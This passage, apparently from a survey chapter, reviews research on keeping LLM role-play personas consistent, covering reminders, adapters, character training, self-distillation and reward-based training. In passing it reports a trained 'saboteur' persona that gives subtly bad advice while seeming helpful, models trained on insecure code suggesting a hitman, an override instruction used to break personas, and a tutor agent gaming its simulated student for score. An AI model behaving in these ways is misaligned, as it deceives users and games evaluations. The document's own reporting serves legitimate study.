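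To estimate the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to be followed by a smaller one, and the expected change is zero at D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was 20.4. With reminders, it was 17.6. Dongre and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although they say that reminders consistently lower D*.

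The fits also don't show that anything pulls a drifting model back. Several of the slopes are close to −1, which values scattered at random around a fixed average would also produce. The fits are still evidence against a steady rise over eight turns.

Different ways of measuring change may explain much of the disagreement with Leins and colleagues, who compared each student with its own behavior at the start of the conversation. GPT-4.1 receives the same history as the tested model, so if the conversation influences both in the same way, the divergence between them need not grow. The conversation partners also differed. An airline's agent keeps asking about the booking, which brings up the customer's goal again, while the friend's questions never restated the student's ADHD. Leins and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason but did not test it. It fits the earlier finding that fixed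 questions about lectures and homework nearly stopped the decline.

The two results can both be true, because a score that cannot go below zero must eventually level off. Drift can therefore be bounded even if almost nothing of the persona is left. If the control students' scores had kept falling by 2.39 points per checkpoint, they would have reached zero within another 13 messages.

### When reminders exaggerate the persona

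Repeating a persona doesn't always bring a model's behaviour closer to it. In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) had 18 models trade a simulated share for 200 days as a cautious, balanced or aggressive investor. One version gave the persona only in the system prompt, while the other also repeated the persona's central instruction before every decision.

When the market had no trend, the daily reminder moved the cautious investor closer to its target share of cash in 17 of the 18 models, but moved the aggressive investor further from its target in 16. The aggressive investor's reminder called for decisiveness and big wins, which encouraged trading when there was no reason to trade.

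With daily reminders, the aggressive investor run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 sounded more in character but made worse decisions. A classifier's score for how well its stated reasons matched the persona rose from 49.5% without reminders to 93.5% with daily ones, while its average distance from the target cash share grew from 0.20 to 0.33. Reminders every 5, 25 or 100 days raised the classifier's score only to about 59%. A legal notice of the same length as the reminder had little effect on any of the three investors' decisions, so the reminder's content mattered more than its position.

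Safder and colleagues interpret their results as showing that an instruction decays over a long context. But they describe the basic agent as stateless, meaning that it decides from its persona and current observations and doesn't accumulate a conversation. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of what reminders do than of how personas fade. If a line about Oskar's impatience with chatter were repeated before every reply, it might make him cut the widow short.

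### Model calls, context space and swings

A fixed schedule needs no measurement, but Leins and colleagues' loop used 28 judge questionnaires for 14 student replies, plus a call to the monitor for each behaviour-specific correction. The loop could use one judge to reduce the number of questionnaires, since a single judge's reliability was already 0.90.

Checking text by its embedding takes even less compute. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a product for coding agents that compares each user message with stored sentences about good and bad conduct. If the message is too close to the bad ones, the product adds a warning for that turn. In a test on six models, the warnings significantly improved only one of four behaviours, resistance to making things up. The score for refusing destructive commands got slightly worse, possibly because the warning spelled out the bad behaviour. The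 check also covers only the user's messages, not the model's replies, so it could miss a persona that had already drifted.

Reinjection takes up context space. The persona in the ADHD trial was only about 160 words long, but a 1,000-word profile inserted in each of 100 rounds would add 100,000 words if every copy stayed in the history. Deleting each copy after use saves this space but changes the earlier text, so the server can no longer reuse its stored computations from that point on. A beta feature from Anthropic lets developers mark a system message to apply only to the current turn. After that turn, the message uses no tokens and the stored computations remain valid.

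Temporary reminders can also make a character swing back and forth. With scheduled reinjection, the ADHD score rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when a reminder was inserted and fell by 5.2 when none was, although the second figure includes the steep early fall. A trainee teacher talking to this student would find them distractible, then composed, then distractible again.

More frequent reinjections reduced the swings only slightly. In separate runs with five reinjections instead of three, the score was 4.6 points higher at the sixth checkpoint, but only the students with five had just received one. At the last checkpoint, both groups had just received one, and the scores were 13.6 and 13.2. A reminder that stays in the context may have a longer-lasting effect, like the one Ding and colleagues inserted into coding sessions.

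One instruction at the start may sometimes be enough, without later reminders. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) compared periodic grounding prompts with a single safety persona in 12-turn conversations. The periodic prompts reduced the model's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. The average scores for the periodic prompts and the single persona differed by only 0.03 points, but the pilot used nine simulated users, too few to rule out a modest difference.

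Corrections can also outlast a conversation without any change to the model's weights. In *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (Li and Wu, 2026), a program looks for bad replies in test dialogues and edits the character's memory, its instructions or the rules for assembling its prompt. It keeps an edit only if the edit helps in further test scenes. Before making an edit, the program has to find the cause of the bad reply. If Oskar forgets a quarrel, the software may never have stored it, the memory search may have missed it, or the model may have failed to use it. A reminder to stay in character could help only in the last case.

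Li and Wu tested 50 characters on five models in conversations of 100 rounds. With corrections, bad replies fell from 14.0% to 4.9%, and in 600 blind comparisons human raters preferred the corrected version 294 times and the original 119 times. This was a company's internal test with AI-generated users, and it measured only the whole system, so we don't know how much each kind of edit contributed.

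## Training a character into the model's weights

Li and Wu's edits carry over to later conversations, but the model still has to read them each time. Fine-tuning removes that step by storing the persona in the weights. The model uses the same weights in round 100 as in round 1, so distance can't weaken the persona. But the model still reads the conversation history and could imitate a run of bad replies there.

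The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects conversations in which Oskar is already in character, written by a novelist or by a larger model with a good prompt. For each of his replies, the training program computes

L = −Σ log P_θ(y_k | x, y_<k), summed over the tokens of the reply

Here x is the text before the reply, y_k is the k-th token of the reply, and θ stands for the weights. The program then adjusts the weights to make L smaller, so the words Oskar used become more probable after x. If x includes his profile, the model can reduce L just by getting better at using profiles, and may become hardly more like Oskar when it isn't given one.

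### Low-rank adapters

A separately retrained copy of a large model for every character would be far too expensive. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way to fine-tune, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For one weight matrix W_0, the new matrix is

W = W_0 + (α/r) × B × A

W_0 has m rows and d columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The rank r is a small number, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 64, B and A together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can reduce the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000.

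The pair of small matrices is called an adapter. A platform can keep one copy of the base model and a small file for each character, and Oskar's file affects only the conversations that load it. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters at once from one base model. *Neeko* (2024) applies the idea to a model that plays many characters, with a separate training phase for adding new ones.

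### Baking a prompt into the weights

A developer who has a good prompt but no collection of dialogues can use the prompt to produce the training data. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, trained an adapter to minimise

D_KL( P_θ(· | u) ‖ P_θ′(·) )

where u is the prompt, θ the original weights and θ′ the new ones. D_KL is the same measure of divergence that Dongre and colleagues used for drift. The original model answers questions with the prompt in place, and the program adjusts the adapter until the model without the prompt gives nearly the same probability to every possible next token. This often took as little as five minutes. With a prompt to be always sad, the answers became sadder gradually as training went on, so a developer could stop early to get a model that is only a little gloomy.

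Bhargava and colleagues then ran the self-chat test of Li, Liu and colleagues, in which two copies of a model talk to each other. The trained models kept to their personas almost equally well throughout, while the prompted models did so less as the conversation went on. One would expect this if the prompt's distance or fading influence partly causes the decline, since the trained models had no prompt.

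Facts transferred less completely. With a news report about the arrest of Telegram's founder in its prompt, the model answered 65% of 20 questions correctly, compared with 55% when the report was trained into its weights. Adding a second report narrowed the gap to 2.5 points. When the researchers stopped training on a fact early, the model sometimes made up related information. The test is tiny, but it suggests that a developer could train Oskar's dry manner into the weights and keep his dog's name in the prompt.

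### The three stages of Open Character Training

Companies that build assistants use fine-tuning to shape the default persona, a practice known as character training, but they haven't published their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 personas into each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas included sarcastic, poetic and loving assistants, and a saboteur that gives bad advice while appearing helpful.

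The first stage is to write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One of the humorous persona's statements is that it finds thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious subjects. Oskar's constitution might include "I would rather talk about an engine than about myself."

In the second stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It is given the statements in its system prompt, told to embody them without mentioning them, and used to answer a large set of user requests. The model being trained, called the student, answers the same requests without seeing the statements. If a user asks how the winter was, the teacher might reply, "Long. The stove earned its keep," and the student might explain that, as an AI, it doesn't experience seasons. The training data includes each request and both answers, but not the teacher's system prompt.

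Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer, y₊, to its own original answer, y₋. For a request x, the standard loss is

L = −log σ( β × [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π gives the student's probabilities during training, π₀ gives its probabilities before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the first logarithm to 5 and lowers the second to −15. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the bracket contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. In an answer of 200 tokens, a logarithm of 5 means each token has become only about 2.5% more likely on average. With a smaller β, the student would have to move further from its original behaviour to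 reach the same loss.

DPO shows the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate, which supervised fine-tuning does not. Here the model learns to avoid the default assistant's voice, which should make it less likely to revert to that voice. But the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it could fall even if the good answer became less likely, as long as the bad answer's probability fell by a larger factor. Maiya and colleagues added a term that directly rewards the probability of the good answer, and a penalty that keeps training stable.

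The third stage uses text that the student writes about its new self. The student answers ten requests 1,000 times each, including one for a Wikipedia-style biography and one for a letter to an earlier version of itself. Two copies of the student also hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with each other. In half of these they can talk about any subject, and in the other half they are invited to reflect on themselves. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts completes the training. In one transcript, a Llama model that had learned to be relaxed explained its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

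The length of the conversations was a compromise. Shorter ones lacked the variety the researchers wanted, and longer ones tended to become too strange to understand, rather like the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 that ended in symbols. Maiya and colleagues suspect that the transcripts teach details of the character that the ten statements leave out, but they did not test this by varying the amount or source of the text.

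### How firmly the trained characters hold

A model's description of its own personality is poor evidence of how it behaves, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits it chose to show. They gave the model two words from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and used a system prompt to tell it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then read the reply and guessed which trait the model had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rate each trait, the way chess federations rate players from game results.

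Training on the loving persona raised the average rank correlation between the three models' preferences from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. The preferences also became stronger, and the models favored traits opposed to the persona less than before, even though the statements described only what the assistant should be like. The convergence is less surprising because all three models learned from the same teacher. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, so the score may partly reflect that model's idea of a loving assistant.

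In a second experiment, the researchers tried to break the characters by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 requests. One, for example, told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to its real identity. A small classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each reply came from. Models that had the persona only in a system prompt often reverted to the default assistant. Activation steering, which adds a vector inside the network, held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Full character training gave the best results on average. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, reports in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Qwen models have a more rigid personality of their own, which is harder to train out.

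This kind of robustness isn't always desirable. One of the eight instructions was simply to respond in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A user might reasonably want that, and a model that stayed sarcastic failed to follow the instruction.

Another test is more relevant to drift. The original model, with no persona, answered a request in its usual manner. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognised the intended persona in this second reply, from 0 to 1. For the last two rows, a judge compared single replies and chose the more coherent one.

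| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, without the third stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full training more coherent than a prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Full training more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

A single assistant-like reply in the history could return some of the partly trained models to their old manner, and the self-written transcripts made them much more resistant to this. The coherence results are weaker evidence, again because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the teacher's answers. Gemma's result of 56.5% against prompting is also close to an even split.

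Maiya and colleagues did not test long conversations. The "Tell me more" exchange has only two replies, and the experiments don't show whether a trained character would recover after fifty assistant-like replies, or how it would sound after a hundred exchanges about recipes.

### On-policy self-distillation

Supervised fine-tuning has a weakness in long conversations. The model is trained to continue from well-written earlier replies, but in use it continues from its own. After one poor reply, it is in a situation that the training examples never covered, so its next reply is likely to be a little worse. Researchers call this exposure bias, and it resembles the imitation problem that Robinette and colleagues found in prompted models.

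*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on conversations that the model generates itself. It uses two versions of the model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a summary of about 100 tokens, with the character's name and main traits. The teacher receives a profile of about 2,000 tokens, which covers identity, personality, knowledge, style and history. The student writes a reply, and at each position in it the teacher computes the probability of every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, because a teacher that changed at every step would be an unsteady target.

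There are two ways to measure how far the student's probabilities, S, are from the teacher's, T. D_KL(S‖T) is large when the student favours words that the teacher considers unlikely, so reducing it pushes the student towards the teacher's preferred words. D_KL(T‖S) is large when the student neglects words that the teacher considers possible, so reducing it preserves variety. OSPD mixes the two at each token k:

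L = Σ [ (1 − g_k) × D_KL(S‖T) + g_k × D_KL(T‖S) ]

g_k = σ( (H_k − μ) / τ )

H_k is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities for the next word, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability. The average entropy is μ, and τ controls how sharply the mixture changes with entropy. Suppose someone asks Sherlock Holmes about tobacco ash. The full profile mentions his monograph on the subject, so the teacher gives the word "monograph" nearly all the probability when the reply reaches it, and the entropy is 0.2. If μ is 1.2 and τ is 1, g_k is 0.27 and the student mostly learns to copy the teacher exactly. For a greeting with an entropy of 2.5, g_k is 0.79 and the student has more freedom to differ from the teacher. In practice, about 38% of tokens had a g_k below 0.3 and 42% had one above 0.7.

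The student also receives less of the profile as training goes on. It starts with about 500 tokens drawn from all five parts and later gets only identity and personality, while the conversations grow from 20 turns to 40. A filter based on GPT-5.1 discards conversations that go badly out of character. An ordinary supervised loss keeps the language fluent; without it, the fluency score fell from 91.7 to 72.4 out of 100.

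Xu and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B model on 8,232 characters from novels. On CharacterBench, a role-play test scored from 1 to 5, it did much better with the short summary than a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | With full profile | With short summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.81 | 2.91 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.23 | 3.00 | 1.23 |
| OSPD | 4.08 | 3.51 | 0.57 |

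The supervised examples included the full profile, and the model mainly learned to use it better. Without the profile, it was barely better than the untrained model. OSPD reduced this dependence, but the trained model with the summary still scored lower than the untrained model with the full profile. A developer with room for another 2,000 tokens would do better to include the profile than to rely on training alone, at least for short conversations.

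The OSPD model's advantage over the supervised one grew as conversations got longer. Xu and colleagues scored how well the replies fitted the profile, out of 100. Between 10 and 60 turns, the OSPD model's score fell from 88.2 to 83.0 and the supervised model's from 82.0 to 60.0. A model trained by reinforcement learning on consistency scores lost 12 points. Asked about his morning routine at turn 32, the supervised model's Holmes said he usually woke early and had breakfast. The OSPD model's Holmes said he sometimes rose at dawn to examine a footprint, and that Mrs Hudson had learned not to expect regularity.

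The researchers think that practice on long conversations taught the model to recover from small slips. An ablation partly supports this. Training on conversations the student had not generated itself lowered the CharacterBench score from 3.51 to 3.29, the largest drop from removing any single component. Beyond 60 turns, all the methods declined faster, and the model began to contradict what it had said more than 40 turns earlier.

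It's less clear what the model has learned from this training. Xu and colleagues excluded the 42 characters who also appeared in the training data from their CharacterBench results. In a separate test, the model scored 3.44 on new characters from familiar genres and 3.32 on characters from unfamiliar ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to be a general skill at building a full character from a short description. The model can also draw on pretraining text about Holmes, but it would have to make up details about Oskar because its weights don't contain facts about him, such as the name of his dog, Pelle.

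The main figures come from single training runs, so small differences between methods may be noise. GPT-5.1 both filtered the training conversations and scored some of the tests, although removing the filter reduced the CharacterBench result only to 3.47. Human raters comparing OSPD with supervised fine-tuning preferred OSPD in 62.8% of comparisons and supervised fine-tuning in 18.8%, but they saw dialogues of only five turns.

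### Simulated officials in long meetings

Models can also be trained to imitate real people, who have left more evidence of how they talk than any character profile contains. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned recordings of public meetings into transcripts that identify each speaker. The transcripts total 1.72 million words and cover meetings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They fine-tuned three large models to write a given speaker's next contribution from the discussion before it. In half of the versions, labels such as "propose motion" or "ask clarification" gave the purpose of each contribution.

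The models then simulated whole meetings, speaking in turn as judges, board members or councillors. To measure drift, the researchers used a classifier to predict the speaker of each contribution and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenth of the meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 with fine-tuning, ignoring the direction of the change. Drift was smaller with fine-tuning in 12 of 18 comparisons.

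The largest improvements came in the court hearings. With labels, accuracy over the hearing fell by 0.448 for the prompted GPT-OSS-120B but rose by 0.127 for the fine-tuned version. Several fine-tuned models became more recognisable towards the end. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because every training example included earlier discussion, which made the nearly empty transcript at the start of a simulation unfamiliar. Without labels, Llama's accuracy fell more after fine-tuning, with an average change across the three kinds of meeting of −0.09, compared with −0.04 when prompted.

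These meetings were long, but the software cut the discussion to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so the system prompt was always close by. The experiment therefore can't show whether trained weights preserve a persona when the system prompt is far back in the context. It does show that training helps when a model continues a transcript that the models have largely written themselves.

Merrill and Srivastava also removed the prompt altogether, which shows how much of each person was in the weights. A separate classifier for each speaker judged whether a contribution could plausibly be theirs:

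| Version, with labels | Full system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 32% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned | 64% | 34% |

The fine-tuned models without a prompt were about as convincing as the untrained models with one, and adding the prompt nearly doubled their score. Training also changed which prompt worked best. When the researchers removed a list of statistics from the prompt, such as how often the speaker asked questions, the fine-tuned models rose from 64% to 89%, while the untrained ones stayed at 32%. Some of the detail a character needs in a prompt may get in the way once the model has learned his habits from examples.

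### Narrow data and lost skills

A persona trained into the weights can be consistent but exaggerated. *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark of trading decisions, describes a Qwen model fine-tuned on 2,202 examples of investors with different personas. The examples for the loss-averse investor were highly unbalanced, and in that role the trained model held its shares almost regardless of the news, whereas a real loss-averse person sometimes sells. A drift test would not detect this problem, because the persona's behavior hardly ever changes.

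Training on more varied data seems to make a persona more believable. Models trained only on insecure code later wished harm on people in unrelated conversations, but they tended to sound like cartoon villains. One told a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Maiya and colleagues' saboteur, trained on a wide range of requests, instead asked a sympathetic question that nudged the user towards leaving him. This response was more worrying because it was more believable.

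Training a character can also have unintended effects. *Character training side effects*, an undated draft, found that most character-trained models took on the intended values, but with side effects, some of which a prompt could reduce. The losses in general ability are usually modest. Bhargava and colleagues found that when models had a task prompt trained into their weights, their accuracy on other tasks fell by at most 3.4%. In Maiya and colleagues' experiments, all three models trained on the loving persona scored within about two points of their original results on the MMLU exam. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with this persona, while Gemma rose by nearly three points. Llama lost over 13 points on MMLU with the saboteur persona, but this may be an intended effect, because that persona's statements call for misleading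 advice.

A platform that uses a separate adapter for each character has to train one for every new character and retrain it whenever a creator rewrites the profile. OSPD avoids this by training one model for thousands of characters, but the run took 18.6 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 4.2 hours for supervised fine-tuning. Both approaches are too slow to update the model between rounds of a conversation. When Pelle moves to the doormat in round 200, the platform has to put that fact in the context or a memory store.

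Characters trained into the weights also transfer poorly to a new base model, according to *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026). An adapter contains corrections to one set of weights, so a developer who moves to a newer model has to train Oskar again, but would only have to copy his written profile.

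## Training on feedback and rewards for staying in character

The training methods described so far need good replies to learn from. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, from people or a judge model, for each reply the model writes. This removes the need to write example replies for Oskar, but someone still has to decide what counts as being Oskar, because the model learns whatever the score rewards.

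### How a score changes the weights

Suppose a user asks how the winter was and the model writes four different answers as Oskar, which a judge scores at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the program compares each score R_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.19. The curt answer that scored 0.9 gets an advantage A of 1.6, and the effusive one that scored 0.4 gets −1.1. Training makes the words of the first answer more likely and those of the second less likely. For each token, the program tries to maximise

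min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% brings no further gain until the program collects new answers. Clipping comes from an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates the expected score with a second network instead of averaging over a group. Most versions also penalise the model for moving far from its original probabilities.

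Direct preference optimisation, as the last section described it, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. PPO and GRPO keep scoring text the model has just written, so the model also learns from situations its own mistakes created.

### The patient who recovers too quickly

Developers use the same kind of loop to train the default assistant persona, with scores that favour helpful and harmless replies. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pushes models towards being too cheerful for some characters. For example, a model playing a depressed patient may stop acting depressed after a few kind words from the therapist.

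Staying in character matters because developers use simulated patients and students to train and test other software. If a simulated patient recovers whatever the therapist does, every therapist will appear effective. In an earlier project on tutoring, the tutor in training could easily talk the simulated student into a learning style that was easier to teach, and so earn a high score without teaching any better.

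### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues measure consistency in three ways, all of which rely on a judge model J that returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they conflict. For a profile P and a character's lines r_1 to r_T, prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the profile:

C_prompt = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t)

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that fit everything the character said before:

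C_line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), with the minimum over all earlier lines i

The minimum means that one conflict with one earlier line is enough for a 0. Suppose Oskar's profile mentions the ferries, his dislike of small talk and his daughter Ingrid, but no dog:

| Line | Oskar's reply | Fits the profile | Fits his earlier lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Long. The dog slept by the stove." | 1 | – |
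| 2 | "Ferry engines, mostly." | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | "I just love chatting with new people!" | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | "Ingrid rings on Sundays." | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | "Never had a dog." | 1 | 0 |

His prompt-to-line consistency is 4/5, or 0.80, and his line-to-line consistency is 3/4, or 0.75. Neither measure catches both mistakes.

For the third measure, question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the profile, with reference answers a_k. The model answers them in character after each line t, giving answers â_(t,k):

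C_QA = (1/(T × K)) × Σ J(a_k, â_(t,k)), summed over all lines and questions

Oskar answers five questions for each of the five lines, which makes 25 answers. If he gets only the small talk question wrong, from line 3 onwards, he scores 22/25, or 0.88.

Line-to-line consistency is a poor measure of drift on its own, because a model that has completely dropped its persona can still be perfectly consistent from one line to the next. In untrained Llama and Mistral models, it rose as conversations got longer, while prompt-to-line consistency fell. Questions about the persona are also a weak test, because the profile is in the model's context when it answers, and models can often describe a persona that no longer shows in their behaviour. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward.

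### A reward for every line

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to play three roles: a partner in open conversation, a student with one of 27 learning styles, and a therapy patient. The training data was about 39,000 lines of dialogue from three small models, in conversations of 10 to 60 lines. In the PPO set-up, each action is a complete line, and the model sees the whole conversation before it. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scores each line separately, which identifies the line where a persona slipped, whereas a single score at the end would show only that something in the conversation had gone wrong.

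The comparison included supervised fine-tuning on the same dialogues and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), an offline method that learns from a fixed set of lines marked as good or bad. PPO and KTO both started from the supervised model. The table gives prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations.

| Role | Untrained | Supervised | KTO | PPO | PPO's gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
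| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The gains are relative to the untrained score. For the patient, the share of lines that broke the profile fell from 34% to 10%.

The largest gain is the least informative about reinforcement learning, since supervised training achieved practically the same gain. It also has little to do with drift, because the untrained model's score in open conversation rose with length, from 0.488 in 10-line conversations to 0.714 in 60-line ones. In one published example of open conversation, a character who is supposed to be from Wisconsin and work for a brewery says in his first line that he grew up in the Pacific Northwest and does search and rescue, so he was out of character from the start.

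The patient role is a better test. The untrained model fell from 0.738 at 10 lines to 0.571 at 60, which looks like drift, and supervised training lowered the average. The PPO-trained model fell only from 0.953 to 0.877. Using a larger model does not solve this problem by itself. In a smaller sample, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.974 in open conversation but 0.639 as the patient, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.989 and 0.459. The gap could mean that preference training works against unhappy characters in particular, but it could also come from a judge that is too strict with patients.

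Each score for a given conversation length comes from about ten conversations, and the test reused existing personas, so it is unclear how well the training would carry over to a new patient. The training did not noticeably harm general instruction-following. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons and the original won 22.9%. The training took about ten hours on several H100 or H200 processors, compared with half an hour for supervised fine-tuning.

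### How reliable the judge is

The same judge that supplied the rewards also measured the results, so their reliability depends heavily on whether people agree with the judge. Thirty annotators rated lines from the dialogues. In the paper's tables, the judge agreed with people 80.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.552, while people agreed with each other 72.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.303. The paper's text gives lower figures, with 76.7% and 0.400 for the judge and 69.2% and 0.063 for people. In both versions the judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other, but the low agreement among people also means that "in character" is a vague standard.

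Some of the published verdicts are wrong. In one, the judge's explanation is that a student's question about Homer fits his taste for connecting subjects, yet it marks the question as a contradiction. In another, a patient with imposter syndrome says he feels that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down, and the judge labels this as inconsistent with his profile. Random errors like the first mostly slow training down. Systematic errors are more serious, because PPO would train the model to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

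### Several rewards at once

A single consistency score also leaves out most of what makes a character enjoyable to talk to. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three scores from GPT-4o, for basic conversation, style and knowledge of the persona. These can conflict. A long answer with bullet points tends to score well on knowledge, but few characters talk in bullet points. A model rewarded only for knowledge scored 4.16 out of 5 for the character's linguistic habits, compared with 4.48 for one rewarded only for style.

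Adding the scores up hides such conflicts. Three answers with scores of (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) all total 2, so ordinary GRPO treats them as equally good, even though the third fails completely on the first measure. MOA instead picks one score to favour at each training step. For each score d, it fits a straight line to the recent averages, predicts the next one, and computes how far the actual average is above the prediction:

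u_d = actual average − predicted average

w_d = exp(β × u_d) / Σ exp(β × u_j)

Here β sets how strongly the weights w respond. If style was on trend to score 0.50 and reaches 0.58, while knowledge is only 0.01 above its trend, style gets the most weight. To keep a high knowledge score from making up for poor style, the program then trains only on the largest set of answers that the style score and the weighted total rank in the same order.

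MOA also has the model write out the character's thoughts before replying, and it includes one answer by GPT-4o in each group of 16. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on two role-play tests.

| Version | PersonaGym (1–5) | RoleMRC (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.58 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 4.34 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with thoughts and GPT-4o's answers | 4.70 | 0.71 |
| Full MOA | 4.75 | 0.75 |
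| GPT-4o, for comparison | 4.85 | 0.62 |

The thoughts and the borrowed answers produced most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO, and the scheme for balancing rewards added a little more. GPT-4o was also the judge in both training and testing. When Claude was the judge on PersonaGym, the trained model and GPT-4o both scored 4.66.

### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and coding, the reward is simpler because a program can check the answer. Some role-play can be set up the same way. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated shoppers preferences and dealbreakers that correspond to real features of 468 products. A shopper stays in character by buying a suitable product that the sales agent recommends, or by leaving if the agent recommends nothing suitable. Even GPT-5.6 did this in only 73% of conversations, and the agent's tone often swayed the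 models.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on shopping for women's clothes, with one combined reward for the whole conversation, and tested it on four other kinds of product. They report that the share of correct decisions rose from 0.417 to 0.652. But the first figure includes women's clothes, where the untrained model already scored 0.812. It averaged about 0.34 on the other four categories, so the improvement was larger than they claim. Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement, raising the score to 0.623 before reinforcement learning began. Prompting the untrained model to write more like a human shopper cut its score to 0.249, so making a model sound more like a real shopper may make its decisions less faithful to the profile.

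*RAIDEN-R1* (2025) cites evidence that general-purpose reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, can make role-play worse. It instead trains models to reason in the first person as the character. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the reasoning itself. Before replying, the model has to name which of ten aspects of the character matter now, such as worldview, emotion or background knowledge, and describe them. A program computes three rewards, based on whether the named aspects match a reference, how many words the description shares with that reference, and how much the reply's wording overlaps with a reference reply. Some characters are easier to score well on, so the program adjusts each reward relative to the average for similar characters.

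Training this way on only 650 examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's CharacterBench score from 3.726 to 3.832, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.589. Consistency with earlier parts of the dialogue improved most, from 3.938 to 4.444, and human-likeness fell slightly, from 3.120 to 3.030. The training examples also came from CharacterBench, so the rise in the average SocialBench score from 0.727 to 0.769 is better evidence. Counting shared words is a crude way to judge a thought, because a model could do well by learning the reference's vocabulary. The human evaluation used four-turn conversations, which are too short to show whether the habit of naming what matters would help Oskar at round 100.

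### What training on mathematics does to a persona

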